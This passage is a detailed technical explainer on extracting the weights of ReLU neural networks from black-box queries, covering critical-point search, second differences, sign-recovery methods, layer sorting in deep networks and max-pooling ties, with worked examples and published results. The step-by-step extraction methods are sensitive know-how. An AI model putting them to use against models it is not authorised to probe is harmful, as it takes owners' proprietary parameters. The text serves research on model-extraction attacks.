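| 0.125 to 0.5 | 2 and −1 | x₁ = 1/3, at height 5/3 | critical point (1/3, 1) |
| 0.5 to 2 | −1 and −1 | same line | no boundary |

The first attempt gives a false hit because the two extended segments meet beyond both corners, where one of them still coincides with f. Once the intervals are short enough, the search finds both corners exactly, at (0, 1) on h₁'s boundary and (1/3, 1) on h₂'s.

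The attacker repeats this along random lines until it has found every neuron. If all N neurons were equally easy to hit, hitting each one twice would take well over N ln N critical points (N ln N is about 620 for 128 neurons). Neurons that rarely change state take longer to find.

### The second difference

At a critical point x, the attacker takes a small step δ forwards and the same step backwards and computes the second difference:

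f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

Inside a linear region, f(x) = Γx + β, so a step of δ changes the output by Γδ and a step of −δ changes it by −Γδ. The second difference is the sum of these changes, which is zero. At a critical point, the contributions of all neurons except one still cancel. The remaining neuron, with weights w, is active on only one side. If the later layers multiply its output by c, the second difference is c·|w·δ|.

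At (0, 1) the example has f = 1, and h₁ is at zero while h₂ is inactive. For a small ε, the results are:

| Step δ | f(x + δ) | f(x − δ) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, 0) | 1 + 2ε | 1 | 2ε |
| (0, ε) | 1 + 4ε | 1 | 4ε |
| (ε, ε) | 1 + 6ε | 1 | 6ε |

The first two rows show that the second weight is twice the size of the first, but not whether the two have the same sign, because the formula contains an absolute value. Weights (1, −2) would also have given 2ε and 4ε. The five queries at (2, 0) in the first section had the same ambiguity. The diagonal step shows whether the signs agree, because the two contributions add up to 6ε if they do and partly cancel to 2ε if they don't. Here the result is 6ε, so the signature is (1, 2) up to a factor.

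At h₂'s critical point (1/3, 1), the same three steps give −3ε, −ε and −2ε. The diagonal result is now the difference of the other two, so h₂'s weights have opposite signs, matching the true weights (3, −1). All three results are negative because h₂'s output weight, c, is −1. The attacker therefore learns the sign of c from these results, but not the sign of the neuron, since w and −w give the same second differences.

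For 784 inputs, this procedure takes 1,568 queries for the single steps, 1,566 for the diagonals and one for the critical point. Measuring each of 128 neurons once would take about 400,000 queries, a seventh of what Carlini and colleagues used. Their attack also has to search for critical points, measures many neurons more than once and refines the results.

The refinement is necessary because a large step may flip a second neuron, while a small one changes the output so little that rounding errors matter. The attacker uses the approximate weights to calculate points where the neuron should be exactly zero. The true boundary passes close to each point, so a short line search finds it, and the attacker refits the weights to the corrected points. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

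### Peeling off a layer

Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, biases and signs, they can calculate its outputs for any input. The remaining layers form a ReLU network whose first layer is the original network's second. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off the layer.

Suppose that h₁ and h₂ no longer feed the output directly but feed a second-layer neuron g = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3). The point (1, 0.6) lies on g's boundary, and both first-layer neurons are active there. Crossing the boundary changes the network's gradient by a multiple of (6, 5), which mixes the weights of two layers. But the attacker already knows that h₁ has weights (1, 2) and h₂ has weights (3, −1), and can solve

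a₁(1, 2) + a₂(3, −1) = (6, 5).

The solution is a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, which are g's weights. In a larger network, the attacker usually can't change one first-layer output without changing the others. Instead, they step in many random directions, calculate how each step changes the first layer's outputs, measure how the slope along each direction changes at the boundary, and solve the resulting linear equations.

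The attacker cannot learn g's weight on a neuron that is inactive at the critical point being queried. The point (0, 1.5) is also on g's boundary, but h₂ is inactive there. A small step does not change h₂'s output, so the gradient changes by a multiple of (1, 2), which reveals nothing about g's weight on h₂. At (1, 0), on another part of the same boundary, h₁ is inactive, so the attacker cannot learn g's weight on h₁. On average, about half of a layer's neurons are inactive at a given input, so a typical critical point reveals only about half of a deeper neuron's signature.

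The attacker fills the gaps by combining several critical points of the same neuron. Suppose one point gives the partial signature (2, 4, ?) and another gives (?, 6, 3). Both contain the second weight, so multiplying the second signature by 4/6 puts them on the same scale, and together they give (2, 4, 2). If the signatures overlap in several weights, a single factor must fit all of them, so the attacker can also check whether the signatures belong to the same neuron. In deep layers, the attacker can still merge the wrong signatures despite this check.

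### Trying every combination of signs

The attacker can peel off a layer only after finding its signs. The signs are easy to find if the attacker can change one neuron's sum while keeping the others fixed, a method that Canales-Martínez and colleagues call Freeze. At (2, 0), a critical point of h₁, a step of ε(1/7, 3/7) raises x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 by ε and leaves 3x₁ − x₂ unchanged. This step changes the output by 2ε, while the opposite step doesn't change it. The neuron is therefore active on the side where its sum increases, so (1, 2) has the right sign.

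A layer with more neurons than inputs does not allow such steps, and many deeper layers don't either, because inactive neurons limit how the attacker can vary the next layer's input. For these layers, Carlini and colleagues try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for n neurons. To test a combination, they collect critical points of one neuron in the following layer by tracing its boundary around its bends, then calculate the current layer's outputs at these points under the guessed signs. If the guess is right, a single set of weights and a bias makes the next neuron's sum zero at every point. A wrong guess almost never allows this, provided the points are varied enough to include both states of every neuron.

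The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, because every guess uses the same set of points. But the computing time doubles with each extra neuron. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) give times of about 36 hours for a layer of 25 neurons and two months for one of 30.

### Finding signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three methods, one each for the first, middle and last hidden layers. All three run in time polynomial in the layer size.

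For the first two layers, they solve a system of linear equations. At an ordinary input, the output changes by a weighted sum of the changes in the layer's neurons, and an inactive neuron has weight zero in that sum. At (1, 0) in the example, a step of ε along x₁ changes the output by −3ε, and a step along x₂ changes it by ε. With the signatures (1, 2) and (3, −1), the weights c₁ and c₂ must satisfy

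c₁ + 3c₂ = −3

2c₁ − c₂ = 1.

The solution is c₁ = 0 and c₂ = −1, so h₁ is inactive at (1, 0) and h₂ is active. If the attacker had recorded h₁ as −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, its sum at (1, 0) would be +1, making it active. This would contradict the solution, so the attacker would know to reverse the sign. A layer of n neurons needs n + 1 queries, but the attacker must be able to vary the layer's input in at least n independent directions.

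Middle layers usually fail this condition. Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked a network with 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On average, small changes to a random input could move the first layer's outputs in 127 independent directions. This number fell to 80 after the second layer and levelled off at 68. It does not halve at every layer because each layer's weights mix the remaining directions before the next ReLUs remove some.

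The neuron wiggle works in these layers without isolating a neuron completely. The attacker chooses a small step in the direction of the target neuron's own weights, because that changes the neuron's sum the most. If that direction is out of reach, they use the closest one available. Starting from a critical point of the target, they take the step forwards and backwards and compare the sizes of the two changes in output. The target contributes only on its active side, so the larger change is probably on that side.

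For h₁ at (2, 0), the step ε(1, 2) changes h₁'s sum by 5ε and h₂'s by only ε. The output changes by 10ε − ε = 9ε on the forward side and by ε on the backward side, so the attacker correctly concludes that h₁ is active on the forward side.

The other neurons can make this test give the wrong answer. Let S be the target's contribution to the change in output on its active side, and R the combined contribution of the others. The output changes by S + R on the active side and by −R on the inactive side. If S and R have the same sign, the output changes more on the active side. If they have opposite signs, the test is right only when S is more than twice the size of R.

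Each test is still more likely to be right than wrong. If R is equally likely to have either sign, half of the tests are right whatever the size of S, and some of the other half are right because S is large enough. Suppose S is more than twice the size of R in a fifth of cases. A single test is then right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over 200 independent tests is right more than 99% of the time. The tests differ because each critical point puts the later layers in a different activation pattern, which changes how every neuron contributes to the output.

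S is large compared with R because two random directions in a space of n dimensions are almost perpendicular. A step that changes the target's sum by 1 therefore changes each other neuron's sum by only about 1/√n, and the roughly n other neurons together change about as much as the target. If the attacker controls only d of the n directions, the target's change shrinks to about √(d/n), which is 0.7 for half the directions and about 0.5 for the 68 out of 256 in the CIFAR-10 network. By this estimate, the method gets gradually worse as the attacker controls fewer directions, whereas the system of equations stops working abruptly.

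The last hidden layer needs the third method. No ReLUs follow it, so its neurons have the same output weights at every input. If one of these weights is very small, the wiggle fails at all of that neuron's critical points, so voting doesn't help. But the attacker can measure constant output weights with second differences, which do not depend on the neuron's sign. Each neuron then contributes a known weight times either ReLU(z) or ReLU(−z), where z is its sum under the guessed sign. The outputs at a few hundred random inputs give enough linear equations to determine every neuron's sign at once.

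### What the first attacks recovered

The 2020 attack recovered complete networks, but only small ones. In the table, the weight error is the largest difference between any true weight and its recovered copy, after matching the order and scale of the neurons.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
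| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

Earlier attacks were much less accurate or used many more queries. The method of Jagielski and colleagues took fewer than half as many queries on the 784-128-1 network, but left a weight error of about 0.3. Rolnick and Körding's method needed about four million queries for the 210-parameter network and failed in ten attempts on the 420-parameter one. The table also shows that deeper networks took more queries per parameter, between about 90 and 330, compared with 24 to 30 for networks with one hidden layer.

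Canales-Martínez and colleagues worked on a much larger scale but recovered only signs, assuming that the attacker already had every signature in the CIFAR-10 network of about 1.25 million parameters. The system of equations found all the signs in each of the first two layers with 257 queries and 16 seconds of computing. The method for the last hidden layer also found every sign correctly, in about three minutes. For comparison, they ran the wiggle on all eight layers with 200 critical points per neuron. It gave the wrong sign for 10 of the 2,048 neurons, but all ten had narrow votes, which flagged them for rechecking.

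A wiggle test took about four minutes per neuron, and about half of that was spent finding critical points. The often-quoted total of 30 minutes is an estimate for a 256-core computer processing a whole layer in parallel. On a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons, the test also recovered every sign in the first two layers, at under 20 seconds per neuron. Without it, the attacker would have faced 2²⁰⁰ combinations of signs per layer.

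### Signatures become the slow part

Foerster and colleagues combined the 2020 signature method and the wiggle in one program and timed them together. They found that 15 critical points per neuron work about as well as 200, which made sign recovery 11 to 16 times faster on ten networks trained on random data. For the 50-neuron second layer of the largest network, recovering the signs took 1.8 seconds instead of 20. Recovering the signatures took about three minutes, so speeding up sign recovery further would hardly reduce the total time.

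The gain was therefore modest. On a 784-64-64-1 network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the total time fell from 150 minutes to 98, with about eight million queries. (The paper gives this network's size as 16,721 parameters, but those layer widths imply about 54,000.) Neither time includes refining the weights, which took many times longer than the rest on MNIST networks. Foerster and colleagues found that the attacker can skip this step, at least if 32-bit precision is enough, or run it while working on the next layer. They also timed each layer on the assumption that the attacker had recovered the earlier ones correctly, so 98 minutes is a best case.

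Foerster and colleagues found neurons for which the vote stayed close or settled on the wrong sign even when more critical points were tested. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected the extra points to correct the remaining errors. The misjudged or undecided neurons have weights similar to those of others in their layer, so any step that moves one also moves the similar ones. R is then no longer equally likely to help or hurt, so the majority vote is no longer justified.

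In a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 128 neurons, reversing one of these signs in the second layer reduced agreement with the original to about 95%, and reversing five reduced it to between 55% and 68%. A single wrong sign also prevents the attacker from recovering the next layer's signatures. Foerster and colleagues therefore propose trying both signs for every doubtful neuron, starting on the next layer under each combination in parallel, and keeping the combination that lets the attacker recover that layer's signatures. This is exhaustive search again, but over only a handful of neurons. In 13 trained networks, the wiggle produced at most four wrong signs per layer. They did not implement the parallel search, and in four of the networks one wrong sign fell outside the doubtful group, so the attacker would have to repeat the votes to catch it.

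Depth is the more serious obstacle. To complete a signature, the attacker needs enough critical points that each neuron in the previous layer is active at at least one of them, and these points become harder to find in each successive layer. In an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, recovering the third layer's signatures took 19 hours and 44 million queries, even though that layer has only 272 parameters. In a network with eight such layers, the attack recovered signatures for only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth in 36 hours.

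Training on real data also makes recovery slower. Recovering the second layer of a 784-64-64-1 network took about two minutes when the network was trained on random data, but 8 or 77 minutes when it was trained on MNIST, depending on the training seed. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to neurons in trained networks that are rarely active, which makes their boundaries hard to find. The attacker's own random choices also affect speed and accuracy. On one network, three runs took over 1,000 seconds each and got between four and ten neurons wrong, while a fourth took 54 seconds and got them all right.

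Later researchers have extended these methods to other kinds of layers and to more restricted access, but have made less progress on deeper networks. In 2026, Chen and colleagues recovered every parameter of a reduced LeNet-5 with three hidden layers, and they knew of no deeper network that anyone had fully recovered from queries alone.

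## Which neuron and which layer does a boundary belong to?

A critical point shows that some neuron changes state there, but not which neuron, or even which layer it is in. A search along random lines finds boundaries from every layer, so the attacker has to sort them before recovering any one layer. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues sorted them by checking which signatures agree. This works in shallow networks but fails at about the fourth layer.

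### Merging signatures

Partial signatures from the same neuron must be proportional where they overlap, and the attacker merges those that are. Doubling (1, 2, 5, ?) makes it match (2, 4, ?, 6) in both shared weights, so the two merge into (2, 4, 10, 6). The signature (1, 3, ?, 3) must come from another neuron, because no factor turns (1, 3) into (2, 4).

The check needs at least two shared weights, because some factor always fits a single one. Each additional shared weight makes an accidental match less likely.

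Merging leaves the attacker with groups of critical points. Carlini and colleagues assumed that any group of more than two points belonged to the layer under attack. If there were more groups than neurons, they kept the largest groups. They expected signatures from deeper layers to almost never agree, because the layers in between mix a deeper neuron's weights differently from point to point.

### Deeper neurons can pass the check

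The small network from the previous section shows how this goes wrong. Its first-layer neurons h₁ and h₂ have weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), and they feed a second-layer neuron g = ReLU(3h₁ + h₂ − 3). An attacker who is still working on the first layer also finds points on g's boundary. At three of these points, (1, 0.6), (0.9, 0.72) and (0.8, 0.84), h₁ and h₂ are both active and g gives the signature (6, 5). Because the signatures match, the attacker wrongly adds a first-layer neuron with that signature.

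Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Navigating the Deep* that this can happen at any depth. If a critical point belongs to a deeper neuron with weights w, solving the attacker's equations gives wM, where M is the local matrix of the layers in between. M depends only on which neurons in those layers are active, so two critical points of the same deeper neuron merge whenever those active neurons are the same. The activation pattern in the layers already recovered can still differ between the two points, so false signatures can fill in each other's missing entries just as genuine ones do.

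False groups are a bigger problem in deep networks, because fewer of the critical points come from the target layer. They are also a bigger problem in narrow networks, because a deeper neuron's points fall into fewer, larger groups. Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using 3,000 critical points. Four of the eight largest groups came from deeper layers.

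Wide networks are much less affected. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026), the end-to-end version of the attack, applied the same test to a network with sixteen layers of 256 neurons. From 100,000 critical points, the test produced 189 groups of more than two points. Only three groups were false, and none of those had more than four points, so a minimum group size is a good filter in a wide network.

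### Following the boundary

To remove false groups, Liu and colleagues first look at the shape of the boundary. A neuron's boundary bends only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. If the neuron is in the layer under attack, the attacker already knows all the earlier neurons and can predict where its boundary runs. If g were in the first layer, its boundary would be the straight line 6x₁ + 5x₂ = 9, which passes through (0, 1.8). The output has no bend at that point, so g is not in the first layer. Its real boundary changes direction before reaching that point, where it meets h₂'s boundary.

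For each critical point, they calculated 100 places where the boundary should meet known ones and queried the network there. A single miss shows that the neuron is deeper, but passing every check doesn't rule that out, because the boundary may not have met an unknown neuron's boundary yet. In the fourth-layer experiment, this test removed only one false group and left four large ones.

The rejected points are still useful, because points that merge usually come from the same neuron. If a group also matches many rejected points, its neuron is probably in a deeper layer. Liu and colleagues discarded a group if the number of rejected points it matched exceeded a tenth of its size, or a fifth in networks with layers of 16 neurons. They also discarded any group that matched even one rejected point and was missing at least half its weights, and any group less than a tenth the size of the largest.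 They chose these thresholds for the networks they tested, and an attacker facing a different architecture has no true weights to use for tuning new thresholds.

The filter can also reject a correct neuron. At (0, 1.5), another critical point of g, h₁ is the only active first-layer neuron, so g's signature, like h₁'s, is a multiple of (1, 2). Matches like this count against h₁'s group even though its weights are correct. Liu and colleagues encountered two such neurons, and they stop counting a point if every neuron they are already sure of is inactive there.

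### Too few active neurons

Merging only helps if the individual signatures are correct, and in deep layers many are wrong. To recover a signature correctly, the attacker has to change the previous layer's outputs in enough independent directions, but the number of these directions cannot exceed the number of active neurons in any earlier layer. If three neurons are active in the previous layer but only two in the layer before it, the three outputs can change in only two independent directions, a problem called rank deficiency.

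For example, suppose the three outputs change by p, q and p + q. A neuron that gives them weights (a, b, c) changes by (a + c)p + (b + c)q. If the true weights are (2, 1, 3), the attacker measures 5 and 4, up to a common factor. But (5, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 1) give the same measurements. The attacker therefore gets a signature that looks complete but is probably wrong, whereas with a partial signature the attacker knows which entries are missing.

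One layer with too few active neurons is enough to cause this, so the risk grows with depth. If each earlier layer independently had a 60% chance of having enough, three layers would all have enough 22% of the time, and seven layers 3% of the time.

Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of possible solutions and intersect it with the set from another critical point. Suppose different neurons are active in the earlier layer at the new point, so that the three outputs change by p, q and p − q. The attacker now measures a + c and b − c as 5 and −2, again up to a factor. Only multiples of (a, b, c) = (2, 1, 3) fit the measurements at both points.

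This example would still fail as a check. With only three shared neurons, almost any two points have a common solution, including points from different neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only if

number of neurons active at both points > 1 + k₁ + k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ count the undetermined directions at each point. In the example both are 1, so the points would have to share at least four active neurons. If nothing is undetermined, the condition becomes the earlier rule that two signatures must share at least two weights.

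In the fourth-layer experiment, the original method could solve for the weights at only 6% of the layer's own critical points. Using intersections made at least 90% of them usable. After the remaining filters, Liu and colleagues had seven groups, all correct. The layer's eighth neuron was never active.

### Results on eight hidden layers

Foerster and colleagues had recovered six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer of an MNIST network after 36 hours. On the same architecture, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.6% of that layer's weights in 40 minutes and at least 95% of the weights in every layer.

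These percentages count a weight as recovered if the copy can safely set it to zero. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues leave such weights out of the count, and the lowest figure for that network becomes about 94%. Both figures assume the attacker already has the earlier layers exactly right.

The share of weights recovered is a poor guide to how well the copy works, so they also report coverage, the share of inputs at which no missing weight is in use. A weight is in use when both neurons it connects are active. The last column of the table is for the complete attack, in which the attacker recovers each layer using their own earlier results.

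| Network (eight hidden layers) | Weights recovered in the worst layer | Coverage if earlier layers are known | Coverage in the complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | 90.6% | 91.8% | 73.5% |
| MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | 90.6% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| MNIST, 16 neurons per layer | 95.3% | 71.4% | stopped at layer 7 |

With the earlier layers known, the copy of the narrower MNIST network lacked only 19 weights that mattered, out of about 6,700. But a quarter of the inputs used at least one of them. Coverage is measured on random inputs, which in the 2026 version range from −1,000 to 1,000 in every pixel, so it doesn't show how often the copy would misread an actual digit.

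Liu and colleagues recovered nothing in the last four layers of a deeper network, which had sixteen layers of eight neurons each. So few directions remained by those layers that critical points almost never met the merging condition. The team expects wider networks to avoid this problem, but intersecting solutions takes much longer in wide networks.

### Neurons that never switch

In the narrower MNIST network, seven of the 64 hidden neurons were inactive at all 200,000 random inputs that Liu and colleagues tried. Such always-off neurons have no critical points to find, but leaving out these neurons and the next layer's weights on them doesn't change the network's output within the range searched. Of the 115 weights that the attack failed to recover in this network, 84 were connected to always-off neurons.

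An always-on neuron has no critical points there either, but the copy still needs its linear term. The two-neuron network from the first section computes f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1. If the attacker only tries inputs with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, h₂ is always on, and f equals 2h₁ − 3x₁ + x₂ + 1. After finding h₁, the attacker can subtract 2h₁ and fit the rest, −3x₁ + x₂ + 1, from a few outputs. A copy without h₂'s linear term would be wrong on all of these inputs. If several neurons are always on, the fit gives only the sum of their linear terms, which is all the copy needs. In a deeper network, the next layer's boundaries also depend on the always-on neuron, so the attacker has to pass its linear term on to that layer, for instance through a connection that skips the neuron's own layer.

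Mistakes on neurons that rarely switch can reduce coverage more. In the complete attack on the CIFAR-10 network, one fourth-layer neuron was active on 98% of inputs. The attacker missed one of its weights, which was in use on 23% of inputs, and the layer's coverage fell to 75%.

The attacker cannot recover some weights from critical points, however many they collect. Take a network with one input x, two neurons a = ReLU(x + 5) and p = ReLU(x − 1), and a neuron q = ReLU(a + 2p − 5) in the next layer. The only critical point of q is x = 0, where p is inactive, so the weight 2 on p has no effect there, although it affects q for every x above 1. Liu and colleagues call such a weight unreachable. One of them, in use on 11% of inputs, was the main reason coverage of the seventh layer in the narrower MNIST network fell to 76%.

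Doubling the number of critical points to 6,000 raised that network's coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%. The wider MNIST network had no unreachable weights that mattered, and its coverage rose from 71.4% to 79.5%. Unreachable weights may still be recoverable in another way. In the small example, the output's slope also changes at x = 1, where p switches on, and the size of that change depends on the hidden weight.

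### Signs and the complete attack

When Liu and colleagues first tried to build each layer on their own earlier results, rounding errors stopped them at the third layer in two networks and the fifth in the other. One cause was the unknown factor in each signature, which ranged from 0.56 to 162 in one layer. This imbalance magnified small errors in the next layer's equations. In the 2026 version, they rescale the equations first. In the third layer of the narrower MNIST network, this made partial signatures about ten times as accurate, and the share of critical points that merged rose from 88.9% to 96.2%. They also refine the weights using the many critical points already collected, so they don't need a separate search.

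Recovering signs was the other obstacle, because the neuron wiggle leaves some votes too close to trust. The 2026 version combines the wiggle with the system of equations instead of trying both signs for those neurons. For example, if a layer has eight neurons but the attacker can move its inputs in only five independent directions, there are too few equations to determine all eight neurons' effects on the output. But if the wiggle clearly shows that three of the neurons are inactive at the chosen input, their effects are zero, and five equations are enough for the other five. The solution shows which of those five are active, and this gives their signs.

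The attacker can get more equations from neighbouring linear regions, as long as the neurons in the target layer and all later layers keep the same states. The unknown effects are the same in these regions, while changes in the earlier layers add new directions.

In the narrower MNIST network, the wiggle alone found every sign in only two of the seven layers after the first, while the combined method found every sign in all seven. The combined method also made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 architecture with eight layers of 256 neurons, where the wiggle got 15 signs wrong using a limited number of critical points. Both tests assumed that the earlier layers were correct.

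The complete attack extracted all eight hidden layers of the two networks with eight neurons per layer. The MNIST network took under two hours and about 300 million queries, or roughly 44,000 per parameter, compared with 30 per parameter for the 784-128-1 network in 2020. The CIFAR-10 network took about 19.5 hours and 930 million queries. In the MNIST network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack recovered only 12 signatures in the seventh layer, and these were too inaccurate for it to find their signs. The abstract's claim that the attack consistently extracts at least eight layers is therefore true of this network only if the attacker already knows the earlier layers.

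### Sorting points before computing signatures

These attacks compute a signature for each critical point before they know which layer it belongs to, so they waste much of that work on points from the wrong layers. *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (Duan and Tang, 2026) first uses the points' positions to separate first-layer points from deeper ones. It searches for critical points on three parallel lines in the same plane. A first-layer boundary is flat, so the three points where it crosses these lines lie on a straight line. In the example, g's boundary crosses the lines x₂ = 0, x₂ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1.2 at x₁ = 1, 1 and 0.5. These points don't lie on a straight line, so g must be in a deeper layer.

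The attacker then computes few signatures for neurons outside the target layer. The number of queries for first-layer signatures grows as d₁d₀ instead of d₀N log N, where d₀ is the number of inputs, d₁ the number of first-layer neurons and N the number in the whole network.

For the second layer, Duan and Tang search the region where every first-layer neuron is active. Second-layer boundaries are flat there too, and they can recover all of a neuron's weights at once from a critical point. This works only if the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons.

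On the 784-input architecture with eight layers of eight neurons, signature recovery took 1.7% of the time and used 3.2% of the queries of existing methods for the first layer, and 3.7% of the time and 0.1% of the queries for the second. In Liu and colleagues' complete attack on this architecture, the first two layers took only about 19 of the 103 minutes spent on signatures, so faster screening there would save less than a fifth of the signature time.

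### Using every output

A classifier that exposes its raw outputs returns one number per class for each query, but most attacks use only one of these numbers. Each output gives the same signature at a different scale and with slightly different rounding error. Abad and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition to find the direction that best fits them all. If no single direction fits well, the attacker has probably crossed more than one boundary and can discard the measurement.

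They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. With 64-bit arithmetic, every method they compared found the directions almost exactly. With 32-bit arithmetic on MNIST-trained networks, the typical largest error in a neuron's normalised weights and bias was 0.00082 for their method and 0.0041 for a single-output method modelled on the 2020 attack. Their method also needed 1,570 queries per neuron instead of about 6,200.

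Combining the outputs reduced the error in direction 13-fold on random networks and 18-fold on trained ones, compared with using one output from the same queries. Abad and colleagues measure this error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered signatures. For small angles, this error grows with the square of the angle, so the angle itself shrank only about fourfold.

Multiple outputs can also help identify the layer. A neuron in the last hidden layer feeds the outputs through fixed weights, so it changes the outputs in the same proportions at every critical point. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the proportions depend on which later neurons are active. Repeated proportions therefore suggest the last hidden layer, as repeated signatures suggest the first, although neither is proof. Attackers can't yet use this to recover a network layer by layer from the last, because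 the proportions don't determine the biases or signs.

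## What does max pooling change?

The methods described so far assume that only ReLUs create boundaries and that a ReLU usually bends the output when it changes state. Max pooling undermines both assumptions. A tie between two neurons in the same window bends the output even when no ReLU changes state, and a neuron with a larger value can hide another neuron's change of state.

### One window with two neurons

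A network with three inputs is enough to show both effects. Its kernel has two weights, (2, −1), and a bias of 0.5. The kernel fits in two positions, which gives two neurons:

u = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

v = 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.5

Both neurons are in the same pooling window. After ReLU and pooling, the output is

f = max(ReLU(u), ReLU(v)) = max(u, v, 0).

There are three linear regions, one for each candidate that can be the largest.

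| Largest of u, v and 0 | f in this region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| u | 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | (2, −1, 0) |
| v | 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.5 | (0, 2, −1) |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

Crossing from the flat region into the region of u changes the gradient by u's weights, (2, −1, 0), just as in a fully connected network. Crossing from the flat region into the region of v likewise changes it by v's weights. But crossing from the region of v into the region of u changes the gradient by (2, −3, 1), and no neuron has those weights.

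### Hidden bends

At the input (0.25, 1, 0), u is zero and v is 2.5. A small change in x₁ makes u positive or negative, but the output stays at 2.5, so no query near this point can reveal that u's ReLU has switched. At (0.25, 1, 6), u is again zero but v is −3.5, so raising x₁ raises the output with slope 2, while lowering x₁ leaves it at zero.

Chen and colleagues call an input like (0.25, 1, 6) a ReLU-pooling critical point. At such a point, a convolutional neuron's value is zero and max pooling still selects it, so every other neuron in the window must be negative. If each of the three other neurons in a 2×2 window were negative half the time, independently of the others, only one zero in eight would be visible after pooling. The pooled value must also pass through the ReLUs and pooling of later layers.

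In practice, these points can be much rarer than one in eight. Chen and colleagues collected 10,000 critical points from a network with two convolutional layers, trained on MNIST. Of these, 1,400 were ReLU-pooling critical points of the first layer and only 15 were of the second.

Max pooling is a problem for the claim by Canales-Martínez and colleagues that their attack needs no modification for convolutional networks. In the example, an unmodified attack would record a nonexistent neuron with weights (2, −3, 1). It could also reject a real one. An attacker who follows u's boundary, as in the previous section, would expect a bend everywhere on the plane 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. They would find none at (0.25, 1, 0) and wrongly conclude that u is in a deeper layer.

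### Ties between neurons

At (2, 1, −1), u and v are both 3.5. This is a pooling switching point, an input at which two neurons in a window tie for the maximum. Both ReLUs stay active nearby, and only the selection matrix changes. The tie lies where

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 2x₂ − x₃ + 0.5,

which simplifies to

2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ = 0.

The bias cancels at every tie because pooling treats each output channel separately, and all neurons in a channel share one kernel and one bias.

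The attacker measures a tie with the same second differences as before. At (2, 1, −1), steps of ε along x₁, x₂ and x₃ give second differences of 2ε, 3ε and ε. Stepping along x₁ and x₂ together gives only ε, so their coefficients have opposite signs. Stepping along x₁ and x₃ together gives 3ε, so their coefficients have the same sign. The coefficients are therefore (2, −3, 1), up to a factor.

For any two-weight kernel (a, b), the coefficients of the tie are a, b − a and −b. The first comes from u alone and the last from v alone. Here the end coefficients are 2 and 1, so a and b are in the ratio 2 to −1. The three coefficients add up to zero for any kernel, because raising all the inputs by the same amount changes both neurons equally and cannot break the tie. The middle coefficient should therefore be −(2 + 1), and it is −3.

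Image kernels work the same way, but the patches overlap more. With the 2×2 kernel 1, 2, 3, 4, a tie between two horizontal neighbours gives the coefficients 1, 1, −2 in one row of pixels and 3, 1, −4 in the next. The outer columns contain the kernel's weights, with the signs reversed on the right, and the middle column contains each kernel row's right weight minus its left.

A layer usually has several kernels, so the attacker also has to work out which kernel produced each tie. In their work on unknown architectures, Liu and colleagues show that the ratio of the first to the last non-zero coefficient is the same for every tie from a given kernel, so the attacker can sort ties by this ratio. The shape of the non-zero part also reveals the kernel size and other details of the architecture. Chen and colleagues use the same ratio to discard ties in which a patch extends over the zero padding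 at the edge of an image, since part of the kernel is then missing.

### From ties to a kernel

Chen and colleagues use these coefficients only to identify which two neurons have tied, which they can tell from where the non-zero entries begin and end. The tie then gives an equation for the kernel.

At (2, 1, −1), the patch of u is (2, 1) and the patch of v is (1, −1). The kernel gives the same sum on both patches, so it must give zero on their difference, (1, 2). This means that

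a + 2b = 0,

and the kernel is (2, −1) up to a factor. A 5×5 kernel with one input channel has 25 unknown weights and each tie supplies one equation, so the attacker collects slightly more than 25 ties and solves the equations together. In deeper layers, they first use the recovered earlier layers to calculate what each patch contains.

Chen and colleagues call this internal differential extraction, after a kind of attack that the cryptographer Thomas Peyrin introduced in 2010 against the hash function Grøstl. An internal differential attack compares two parts of the same input, whereas an ordinary differential attack compares what happens to two inputs.

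Recovering a kernel from ties is more accurate than reading it from a ReLU-pooling critical point, because the final equations have only 25 unknowns. At a ReLU-pooling critical point, the attacker has to solve for a weight on every input of the layer. For a 32×32 image, that means 1,024 unknowns, even though all but 25 of them are zero. Measurement errors then produce small nonzero weights where the true weights are zero.

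Ties are also easier to find. Of the same 10,000 critical points, 6,487 were first-layer ties and 1,548 were second-layer ties, about a hundred times the number of second-layer ReLU-pooling critical points. Recovering the second layer from ties took about 23,000 queries, compared with about 63,000 from ReLU-pooling critical points.

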